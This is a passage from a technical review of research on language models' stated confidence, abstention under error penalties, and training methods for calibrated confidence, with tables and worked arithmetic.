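Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having produced an answer as evidence that the answer is right. On MMLU, though, the testers supplied the answers, and a model would have chosen at most one of the four options itself, so the label alone was evidently enough to raise confidence. The effect also appeared on open questions, where it increased the ECE of stated percentages by 14.8 points on a version of MMLU without options and by 8.0 points on grade-school maths.

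### Readiness to commit

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that stated confidence mainly reflects whether a model would stand by its answer. In the experiment, a model first answered a question and stated its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. It then saw its answer again and chose either to give it to a user or to reply "I don't know".

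Kumaran tested eight models, four of them reasoning models, and measured how well the confidence from the first phase predicted whether the answer was right and whether the model later kept it. Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and confidence format, the AUROC for whether the model kept its answer was on average 0.16 higher than the AUROC for correctness. For recalibrated token probabilities in the four non-reasoning models, the average difference was only 0.015.

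A gap like this can arise even if stated confidence is a perfect estimate of the chance of being right. In the 1,000-case example, the true chances have an AUROC of 0.81 for correctness. If the system abstains whenever the chance is below 0.8, the same chances predict its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The gap is 0.19, larger than the one Kumaran found.

Kumaran recognises this problem and tries to rule it out by removing the part of stated confidence that token probabilities can predict. If stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness, and token probabilities captured the model's evidence, the remainder would be noise. In the non-reasoning models, the remainder of confidence stated on a ten-level scale still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness only about as well as chance, with a median of 0.49.

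This makes the simplest version of the rival explanation unlikely, but a mistaken estimate could produce the same result. Suppose a model's estimates are too high on geography questions for reasons that don't affect its token probabilities. It would state high confidence on those questions and keep its answers, though they were no more likely to be right. Its stated confidence would still be an estimate, though a bad one, of the chance of being right. The test is also harder to apply to reasoning models, where token probabilities ranked answers less well than stated confidence did in four of seven comparisons.

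Kumaran also applied a simple classifier to the internal activity of Gemma 4 31B, taken just after the model answered and before it received the request to keep the answer or abstain. The classifier predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. With activity from just before the answer, the AUROC was 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness. Kumaran then altered the activity along a direction associated with stated confidence but not with token probabilities. Shifting it towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, while shifting it towards high confidence had a smaller effect.

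So stated confidence and the decision to abstain seem to share an internal cause, at least in this model. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also found that stated confidence predicted abstention in four models after accounting for token probabilities, although token probabilities were better at identifying right answers. Neither result explains why stated confidence is too high on average. Kumaran suggests that training may reward a cautious or confident style without tying it to correctness, but the experiments don't test this.

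### Noise

Some overconfidence on hard questions could arise even if a model had no bias toward high numbers. Suppose half of a test's questions are easy and the model gets 90% of them right, while the other half are hard and it gets 50% right. Its overall accuracy is 70%. The table compares three ways it might state its confidence.

| How the model states confidence | Average on hard questions (50% right) | Average on easy questions (90% right) | ECE | AUROC |
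| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% if hard, 90% if easy | 50% | 90% | 0 | 0.74 |
| The same, but with the two figures swapped on a random quarter of questions | 60% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| 70% on every question | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.50 |

In the second row, random swaps make the model overconfident by 10 points on the hard questions and underconfident by 10 points on the easy ones. Its average confidence still equals its overall accuracy. Answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right 80% of the time, and those with a stated confidence of 50% are right 60% of the time.

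The third row is another constant score. It is perfectly calibrated on the whole test but overconfident by 20 points on the hard questions alone. The choice of questions could therefore account for part of the large calibration errors on tests such as Humanity's Last Exam.

Michael and colleagues measured a hard-easy effect of this form on LifeEval. Kumaran's results also suggest that stated confidence often carries little information about which answers are right. For the non-reasoning models, its AUROC for correctness was between 0.51 and 0.68. Similarly, Lee found that average stated confidence on three texts varied much less from model to model than accuracy did.

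Noise of this kind cannot explain why a model is overconfident on average across the kind of questions it usually gets. The models that Michael and colleagues tested stated an average confidence of 88% and got 79% of answers right. Either something else raises their stated confidence, or their usual level of confidence suits easier questions than those in the tests. Asking for a confidence figure many times and averaging the results would remove the random variation, but not all of the error. If the swaps in the second row happened independently each time, the average would settle at 60% for every hard question and 80% for every easy one. Easy questions would again rank above hard ones, but both figures would still be 10 points off. Averaging would not help a model that can't recognise hard questions.

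### The measurement itself

Testers can also get different results from the same answers. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five small open models on four datasets (20 combinations). They held each answer, its stated confidence and its mark as right or wrong fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they read its token probabilities.

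| Score | Average score | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | Not compared | 0.702 |

A tester would conclude that stated confidence ranks answers better when using the bare question, but not when using the original prompt, where the other score does better. The order of the two scores clearly reversed in 8 of the 20 combinations. Most of the change came from the instructions in the prompt. Telling the model to give a short guess, without asking for its confidence, was enough to remove the advantage of stated confidence on average.

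The result also depends on whether the tester divides a label's probability by the total probability of all the valid labels. When Xie and colleagues did this for Gemma 3 4B on a set of yes-or-no questions, AUROC rose from 0.457, slightly worse than chance, to 0.788.

The marking rule affects apparent overconfidence more directly. Kim and Kang found that requiring an exact match with the reference answer lowered measured accuracy by an average of 10.6 points across 15 of their combinations. Stated confidence was already above accuracy in all 15, so the stricter rule made the models look more overconfident by the same amount, even though their output had not changed.

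Stated confidence also varies with wording that doesn't affect correctness. Kim and Kang had models rate answers supplied to them. On trivia questions, the models gave the reference form of a right answer 11.4 points more confidence than another accepted form. Across all the datasets, they gave a right answer only 5.6 points more than a plausible wrong one. When a model had answered a question wrongly, it gave its own wrong answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer, although the prompt didn't identify who wrote either. Kim and Kang note that this may be because the answer agrees with the model's existing beliefs, not because the model wrote it.

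These effects help explain why studies disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is better calibrated. They also matter when setting a threshold. Kim and Kang found that a recalibration fitted to token probabilities under one prompt did not carry over to another, so they advise setting the threshold with the prompt the system will use in practice.

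## Stated confidence used as a stop rule

A model's stated confidence can be used in two ways to decide whether to give an answer. An outside program can compare the number with the threshold τ and withhold the answer if the number is lower, or the prompt can specify the penalty for an error and leave the decision to the model. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and abstaining earns 0, so that τ is 0.9. If the model states 60%, the program withholds the answer, but a model deciding for itself may answer anyway. The program's results depend only on how good the stated numbers are, while the model's results depend on how it makes the decision, which may have little to do with the number it states.

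### Announcing a penalty for errors

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined both uses with a test called RiskEval. The prompt tells the model that it is a careful expert test-taker and that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and replying "ABSTAIN" earns 0. It then asks for the model's best answer and a numeric confidence. Only λ varied, from 0.1 to 100. The best confidence threshold for answering rises from 0.09 to 0.99 over that range, but the prompt didn't state it, so the models had to work it out from the penalty.

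The questions came from three tests of very different difficulty: 128 from Humanity's Last Exam, all 198 from GPQA Diamond, and 128 from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The ten models included GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without its reasoning mode. A second model extracted the answer and the confidence from each response, and a third marked the answer.

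The models kept answering almost everything as the penalty rose. Their stated confidence also hardly changed, as it should, because the penalty for an error doesn't affect the chance of making one. The clearest example is GPT-5-nano on GPQA Diamond. At penalties of 10 or more, its average stated confidence was 67.5%, far below the threshold for answering, which was at least 91%. Its decisions agreed with the optimal rule on only 0.5% of the questions, so it must have answered nearly every question that the rule would have skipped.

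A second version of the prompt told the models to abstain if they were not confident enough. This made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have a deep-seated preference for answering. The wording may also have contributed, since both prompts ask for a "best answer" and neither specifies how much confidence is enough.

### Enforcing the threshold from outside

The team then calculated what each model would have scored if a program had applied the threshold to its stated confidence. To make scores comparable across penalties, they divided the average points per question by 1 + λ. The table gives the results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more.

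| Model | Average stated confidence | Score when the model decides | Score when a program applies τ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 50.6% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76.1% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67.0% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.7% | −0.795 | −0.115 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 88.8% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.7% | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.2% | −0.842 | −0.185 |
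| Gemma 3n | 87.5% | −0.862 | −0.295 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 93.5% | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 84.7% | −0.775 | −0.462 |

The program improved the score of all ten models. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that models often know how uncertain they are but fail to act on it. But even with the program making the decisions, all ten models scored below 0, the score a system would get by abstaining on every question.

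A little algebra shows why the numbers themselves must be at fault. If the system answers a question with a chance a of being right, it expects a − λ(1 − a) points. Dividing by 1 + λ gives a − τ. Over a whole test, therefore,

normalized score = coverage × (accuracy on the answered questions − τ).

The score is negative only if accuracy on the answered questions is below τ. The program accepts an answer only when the stated confidence is at least τ, so if that confidence were calibrated, accuracy would also be at least τ, and the score could fall below 0 only by chance. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored −0.462, which means that accuracy on its accepted answers was at least 46 percentage points below τ. Although the program required more than 90% confidence, at most a little over half of the answers it accepted were right.

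The last two columns show roughly how much loss each failure causes. For Gemini-3-Flash, letting the program decide removes about two thirds of the loss, and the remaining third comes from overconfidence. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, it removes only 40%. GPT-5-nano's loss almost disappears, but probably because its stated confidence so rarely reached 0.9 that the program rejected nearly everything. Abstaining on every question would do almost the same without a confidence score.

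Large penalties also leave little to gain by answering. A model that got every question right would score 1 − τ, which is 0.09 at λ = 10 and 0.01 at λ = 100. This is why the scores on easier tests are close to zero. On GPQA Diamond at the same penalties, the program again improved all ten models, but only three scored above 0, and the best score was 0.007.

On GSM8K, all ten models except Gemma 3n ended with a score above 0. The program slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's score, from 0.005 to 0.002. GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was 81%, but it got about 97% of the problems right, so the program withheld almost all of its answers, most of which were correct.

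Two of RiskEval's other measures, policy consistency and regret, treat the model's stated confidence as its true chance of being right. Policy consistency is the share of questions on which the model's decision matches the rule, and regret is the expected loss from departing from the rule. A model that always stated 100% confidence and always answered would get a perfect result on both, however many of its answers were wrong. Qwen3-Next had the lowest regret of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, 0.025, because it stated such high confidence that answering looked nearly optimal.

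### The rule applied to open conjectures

Khaitan and colleagues collected forecasts from GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which gave each of 87 open conjectures at least a 50% chance of being resolved and went on to resolve nine. Suppose the model works on each conjecture it accepts, gaining 1 point for resolving it and losing λ points for failing. At λ = 3, the threshold for accepting a conjecture is 0.75, and 17 of the forecasts reach it. The model resolved four of those 17, so its score would be 4 − 13 × 3 = −35, compared with 0 for declining all 87.

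| Threshold τ | Error penalty λ | Accepted | Resolved | Score implied by the forecasts | Actual score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 1 | 87 | 9 | +20.3 | −69 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 17 | 4 | +3.0 | −35 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 9 | 3 | +1.5 | −21 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −9 |

The losses shrink as the threshold rises only because the rule accepts fewer conjectures. The forecasts for the 17 conjectures rated 0.75 or higher add up to 13.5 expected successes, more than three times the actual number.

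The same forecasts were more useful for choosing where to start, since the model resolved conjectures at or above 0.75 at 3.3 times the rate of those below. Using this difference requires setting the threshold from results instead of from the penalty. At λ = 0.2, for example, Chow's threshold is 0.17. Every forecast exceeds it, so the rule accepts all 87 conjectures and scores 9 − 15.6 = −6.6. Working only on the 17 with the highest forecasts would have scored 4 − 2.6 = +1.4.

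That gain is easy to find afterwards and may not hold up on new conjectures. Khaitan and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in the ranking by resampling the problems in groups that kept conjectures with related proofs together. Their 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes chance (0.5). They also warn that the model may have put more effort into some conjectures than others, which could have produced part of the ranking. For that reason, they say, the comparison does not establish that choosing conjectures by forecast would save computing time.

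### Evidence that models do use confidence

RiskEval suggests that models ignore their uncertainty when deciding whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, argues that they use it. Kumaran and a team from Google DeepMind and Princeton gave 1,000 factual questions, each with four options, to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The experiment had four phases:

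1. The model answers with no option to abstain. The team records its recalibrated token probability and, in a separate pass, its stated confidence on a ten-level scale.
2. The model gets the same questions with a fifth option, which is to abstain.
3. The team alters the model's internal activity as it chooses among the five options. Only Gemma took part in this phase.
4. The prompt tells the model to abstain if its confidence is below a given percentage.

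Because confidence was measured in the first phase, the option to abstain couldn't have affected it. In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, more often when its first-phase confidence had been low. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when that confidence was about 77%. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty, its topic, or how easily a search could find relevant text.

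GPT-4o gained little from abstaining. Its accuracy rose from 63.7% on all the questions to 69.1% on those it answered. If its preferred answers stayed the same between phases, it gave up about 337 right answers to avoid 229 errors. Abstaining on the same number of questions at random would have avoided about 205 errors. A model can rely on its confidence to decide when to abstain and still abstain on many questions it would have answered correctly.

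The third phase tested whether confidence causally affects abstention or only correlates with it. The team took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, and 25 on which the two were close. They used the difference between its average internal activity on the two sets to steer its confidence up or down. On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 7.0% when steered towards high confidence, and 66.5% when steered towards low confidence.

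This is strong evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it is an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. The team chose the two sets of questions partly by the probability Gemma gave to the abstain option, so the direction may encode an inclination to abstain as well as, or instead of, confidence in the answer. Their statistical analysis attributes 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence, but it counts a drop in the abstain option's probability as such a shift.

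In the fourth phase, the prompt told the model to judge privately how likely its answer was to be right, and to give the answer only if that likelihood was above a threshold. Otherwise it was to choose "5" to ask an all-knowing model for advice. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, but it followed the instruction only loosely. When its first-phase confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46. DeepSeek's choices depended almost equally on its confidence and the threshold, while Gemma's depended more on the threshold.

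### Whether the findings conflict

The two studies differ in almost every part of the design.

| | Wang and colleagues | *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction about risk | A penalty for errors | A general warning, or a threshold in percent |
| How the model abstains | Writes "ABSTAIN" instead of the answer requested | Picks option 5 from a list |
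| Questions | Hard science, expert questions and school maths | Factual questions with four options |
| Confidence measure | Stated confidence | Mainly token probability, with stated confidence as a second measure |
| Models | Ten, five of them from the GPT and Gemini families | Four, all without reasoning |

Kumaran's team mostly tested whether a model abstains more on questions where it is less confident, while Wang and colleagues tested whether it abstains more when errors are penalized more heavily. A model with a fixed internal confidence cutoff would abstain more on low-confidence questions but would not adjust to the penalty, so both results could be true of the same model.

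In the fourth phase, however, the instructed threshold did move the cutoff. The most likely explanation is that models can follow the instruction "answer only if you are more than 90% confident" but do not work out that a 9-point penalty implies the same threshold. The arithmetic is easy for models that solve GSM8K problems, so perhaps they fail because they never attempt it. Giving the same models the same questions under both wordings would test this, but neither study did so.

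Stating a threshold doesn't always make a model abstain. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The team had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and 13 of them produced more than 80% abstention at a threshold of 100%. The team used the paraphrase that produced 100% abstention in the main experiment. They also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase.

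These choices make sense for studying how abstention works, since a model that never abstains provides no abstentions to analyse. But the experiment therefore can't show how often models abstain sensibly under an ordinary prompt. Wang and colleagues' models also rarely abstained, so they might have been left out for the same reason as Llama.

Wang and colleagues raise the possibility that a model's decisions follow an internal probability that is poorly reflected in its stated confidence, which could also reconcile the results. Kumaran's team found only a modest correlation, about 0.3 to 0.4, between stated confidence and token probability. A decision that looks irrational given the stated confidence may therefore look less irrational given a better measure of the model's uncertainty. This wouldn't justify the decisions in RiskEval, because they lost the models points whatever the internal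 probabilities were.

### Paying a model to abstain

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, got models to abstain much more often by changing the prompt. The new prompt awards 1 point for a right answer, deducts 1 for a wrong one, and awards 0.4 for "I don't know". It also asks for a confidence between 0 and 1 and lists five short principles about truthfulness, humility and evidence. When the model abstains, it must still give its best guess, so the team can see which abstentions avoided an error.

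With no special instructions and its reasoning set to minimal, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many about obscure people and things. It got 53.3% of those answers wrong. The next table shows the results as parts of the prompt are added one at a time. All three versions of the prompt ask for a confidence figure.

| Prompt | Coverage | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
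| Payoffs for right and wrong answers only | 84.8% | 48.6% |
| The same, with 0.4 points for abstaining | 68.9% | 41.8% |
| The same, with the five principles | 56.4% | 35.5% |

The reward for abstaining clearly has an effect, but probably not because the model calculates expected points. Subtracting 0.4 from all three payoffs and dividing by 0.6 gives RiskEval's payoffs with λ = 2.33, and both versions have a threshold of 0.7. A model that maximized its expected score would treat the two versions alike. GPT-5-mini hardly responded to penalties in RiskEval, so the mention of a positive reward may be what causes the effect.

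The team kept the full prompt and varied only the points for abstaining, and the results support this. The average points below follow from the published coverage and error rates.

| Points for abstaining | Threshold τ | Coverage | Selective risk | Average points | Points for always abstaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 58.9% | 36.7% | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 56.4% | 35.5% | 0.34 | 0.4 |
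| 0.6 | 0.8 | 59.1% | 37.6% | 0.39 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 60.5% | 37.9% | 0.46 | 0.8 |

Quadrupling the reward for abstaining should have made GPT-5 mini much more selective, but the model answered slightly more questions. At the largest reward, it should have answered only when it had at least a 90% chance of being right, but only 62% of its answers were right. It did better than it would have by always abstaining, but only at the smallest reward.

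Zong and colleagues also tried extreme payoffs, without the five principles. Raising the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100 changed the selective risk from 41.8% to 42.5%. They then made abstaining worth 40 points, with a right answer still worth 1, so abstaining was always the better choice. GPT-5 mini abstained more, but it still answered 68% of the questions it could get right.

Asking for a confidence figure mattered as much as the payoffs. Removing that request from the full prompt cut coverage from 56% to 25%, and the model withheld many more right answers along with the wrong ones. So stating a number can affect the decision whether to answer, even when the model doesn't compare that number with the correct threshold.

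I-CALM also allows a direct comparison of the two uses of stated confidence. In one column below, the model gets the full prompt and decides whether to answer. In the other, a program ranks answers by the confidence the model stated under a plainer prompt and accepts the same share of them, taking the highest-ranked first.

| Model on PopQA | Coverage | Selective risk when the model decides | Selective risk when a program ranks by stated confidence |
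| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 56.4% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70.6% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.7% | 51.5% | 57.1% |

The program did better for GPT-5 mini, the model did better for Llama, and there was little difference for Gemini. The paper's introduction reports that the model improved the quality of abstention by 28.7% over the program, measured as the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. This figure averages a 78% gain for Llama, a 16% gain for Gemini and an 8% loss for GPT-5 mini, so most of it comes from Llama, the oldest of the three models.

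The program has an easier task here than in RiskEval, because accepting a set share of the answers requires only a good ranking.

Zong and colleagues compared the prompts again with five models on three sets of questions. In 14 of the 15 combinations, the full prompt separated right from wrong answers better than the versions without the principles or the reward. All five models are small or low-cost, and the newest, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, dates from March 2026. Larger models may respond differently to the size of a payoff, particularly if they can reason about it before answering.

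## Ways to get a usable confidence score from a language model

A program can apply Chow's threshold to a model's answers, but only if it has a number close to the probability that each answer is correct, at least near the threshold. Researchers have tried to get this number by using labelled answers to learn which ones to release, training the model to state better numbers, asking for the number at a different time, and using more computation on each question. Most of these methods work less well on new kinds of question.

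### Learning which answers to release

Terven and colleagues compared two of these approaches on Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model that answered short factual questions from memory. A right answer earned 1 − τ points, a wrong answer lost τ, and abstaining earned 0. This is RiskEval's score divided by 1 + λ. They tested each system at thresholds τ of 0.65 and 0.85 and averaged the results.

The team's baseline, a calibrated filter, takes the model's P(True) for its own answer, corrects it by Platt scaling on 500 labelled TriviaQA answers, and releases the answer if the result is above τ. The learned selector replaces P(True) with the output of a fine-tuned copy of the model. The team collected four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, marked all 8,000 against the reference answers, and trained the copy to predict "True" or "False" from the question and answer alone. They then calibrated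 its output in the same way. Both systems judged the same test answers, so any difference in their results comes from the score.

| System, on 2,000 new TriviaQA questions | Coverage | Selective risk | Average points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model decides, knowing the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Filter without calibration | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
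| Best reinforcement-learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |
| Always abstain | 0% | Undefined | 0 |

The selector beat the calibrated filter in all three training runs. The average gain was 0.018 points per question, with a 99% interval of 0.010 to 0.026.

The averages combine two different results. Most of the selector's extra points came from the looser threshold, τ = 0.65, where both systems answered about 40% of the questions and the selector reduced the selective risk from 23.0% to 16.2%. Nearly all of its extra coverage came from the stricter threshold, τ = 0.85, where the filter released only two answers out of 2,000, while the selector answered 20.9% of the questions with a risk of 11.3%.

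The selector also had far more labels than the filter, so the team fitted Platt scaling to P(True) with the same 8,000 labels. Platt scaling can't change the order of the answers, so the AUROC stayed at 0.779, compared with 0.852 for the selector. The labels helped only a model that could learn something new from the questions and answers.

The reinforcement-learning variants trained Qwen3-14B itself to answer or write "IDK", with the points as its reward. The variants differed in how many responses each update compared, whether the model saw each question with one threshold or three, and whether the reward depended on the threshold. None of these changes gave a consistent gain. All three 99% intervals included zero, and the direction of the effect differed between runs. Even in the best variant, raising the threshold in the prompt from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage by only 2 percentage points.

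Terven and colleagues point to one likely difficulty. Training compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same question. If all eight responses are answers, raising τ lowers every reward by the same amount, so the comparison doesn't change. With four right answers and four wrong ones, each right answer gets a weight of +0.57 and each wrong one −0.57, whether τ is 0.65 or 0.85. The model can learn how heavily errors are penalized only when at least one of the eight responses is an abstention.

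These results don't show that reinforcement learning can't teach abstention, because each run used only 504 questions, a quarter as many as the selector had. But the selector also took less time to train. Its three runs took 1.9 hours in total, compared with 23.7 hours for the twelve reinforcement-learning runs.

### Moving the score to new questions

The team then applied the same systems to 500 questions from NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, without refitting anything. The selector averaged −0.012 points, better than the filter's −0.031 but worse than always abstaining.

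The selector still ranked answers fairly well on NQ-Open, with an AUROC of 0.787, about the same as P(True) on TriviaQA, but its probabilities were no longer well calibrated. At τ = 0.85, it released only answers with an estimated probability of being right above 85%, and 66% of them were right. At τ = 0.65, 54% were right. A higher threshold might have produced a positive score, but finding it would require labelled NQ-Open answers.

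Some of the shortfall comes from the marking, which required an exact match with a reference answer. An annotator, helped by ChatGPT, reviewed 150 responses from the two datasets and found that 40 the program had marked wrong were right. Correcting those labels raises the selector's score on NQ-Open to −0.004 (95% interval −0.015 to 0.006). Most responses remain unreviewed, so the selector may be no worse than abstaining on NQ-Open, but there is no evidence that it is better.

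Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, described this problem for an earlier kind of model. They trained a BERT model on SQuAD, in which each answer is a phrase from an accompanying passage. They tested it on an equal mixture of SQuAD and a dataset not used in training, and measured how many questions it could answer while keeping 80% of its answers correct.

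| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The model's own probability | 48.2% |
| Calibrator fitted on SQuAD | 53.7% |
| Calibrator fitted on SQuAD and a third dataset | 56.1% |
| Perfect ranking of the same answers | 74.9% |

The calibrator was a simple classifier that predicted whether an answer was right from the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. Both versions used 4,000 labelled answers. Taking half of them from a third dataset helped, even though the test questions came from a different one. A designer who can't label the questions users will ask may still gain from labelling a variety of other questions. But Kamath and colleagues used the test results to find the 80% point, so their figures measure how well the scores rank answers. A working system would have to find that threshold in advance, the step that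 failed on NQ-Open.

Anyone with access to a model's internal activity can train a small classifier, or probe, to predict from it whether an answer is correct. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trained a probe on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and tested it on the harder problems of OlympiadBench, then did the reverse. The probe beat every baseline in both directions, using the threshold from the training set. This is encouraging, though both datasets are mathematics. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) found that more complex probes did not consistently transfer better than linear ones.

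### Rewarding an honest number

Another repair is to make the stated confidence count during training, since the usual reward for correctness ignores it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from this reward. If c is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward becomes

y − (c − y)².

A right answer now earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

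p × [1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p) × c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)².

The last term is zero when c = p and reduces the expected reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so it should also give the answer most likely to be right. If a model has a 0.6 chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.36 if it states 60%, but only 0.21 if it states 99%.

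Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model that has a 0.6 chance of being correct and states 60% confidence has an expected reward of −0.24, while a model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0% gets 0, the highest possible reward. Adding the reward for correctness removes the incentive to answer wrongly, because the expected reward for the honest answer rises to 0.36 and the reward for the deliberate error stays at 0.

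Some proper scoring rules cannot replace the Brier score in the combined reward. The logarithmic score, for example, gives a penalty of −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. If a model has a 0.6 chance of being right and reports it honestly, its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07. It would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0. The same is true for any chance below about 0.65. Damani and colleagues prove that the combined reward favours the likelier answer only if, at every honest confidence p, the penalty for a right answer exceeds the penalty for a wrong one by no more than the reward for being right. For the Brier score, the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds the reward of 1. For the logarithmic score, it grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no fixed reward for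 correctness is large enough.

The team tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B with 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They often removed one or both paragraphs to create questions the model couldn't reliably answer. The model gave an answer, wrote down what might be wrong with it, and then stated a confidence. The last two columns are averages over six other datasets, covering trivia, science, maths and common sense.

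| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

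Training with the correctness reward alone produced a model whose expected calibration error (ECE) equals its error rate, as happens when a model assigns close to 100% confidence to nearly every answer. Adding the Brier term to the reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one percentage point and reduced the ECE to 0.03. The model trained with the Brier term also did slightly better than a separate classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to evaluate the first one's answers.

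On the other datasets, the improvement was large but the result was still poor. Damani and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the model still sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

The reward mattered more than the written analysis. When the team told the trained model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the model with the correctness reward to write an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combination of rewards and also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

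When the team trained on maths problems instead, the separate classifier did better than the Brier-trained model, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. Both had an ECE of 0.10. The Brier-trained model caught up after a warm-up on 500 example analyses, but its accuracy on other subjects then fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

### Training on the scoring rule directly

Reinforcement learning is an indirect way to train a model to give a confidence score. According to *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), it is the right tool when a system sees only the outcome of the action it took. If the correct label is known, training directly on the scoring rule leads to the same optimum without the random variation that sampling adds.

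Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do this for stated confidence. After the model has answered, they read the probability qᵢ that it gives to each whole percentage i from 0 to 100. The training loss is

Σ qᵢ × (y − i/100)²,

which is the Brier score the model can expect if it picks its percentage at random from those probabilities. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage nearest to p. For p = 0.667, that is 67%.

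Training took four minutes and used 2,000 HotpotQA questions, each with one labelled answer. The table compares each model before and after training. The last two columns are averages over four datasets not used in training.

| Model | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 | 0.52 → 0.65 |
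| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.60 → 0.68 |

Qwen2.5-7B was still off by 42 points on questions from the dataset it trained on. Under a proper scoring rule, a model gets its best expected score by reporting its honest probability, but a short training run may end with the model still far from doing that. Li and colleagues note that calibration in practice also depends on the data, the model and the course of training.

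The method can also help with models that outsiders can't retrain. When Li and colleagues had their tuned Llama rate GPT-4o's answers, the ratings had an average ECE of 0.10 over the five datasets, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. The ranking improved less, from an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.63.

### Asking before the answer

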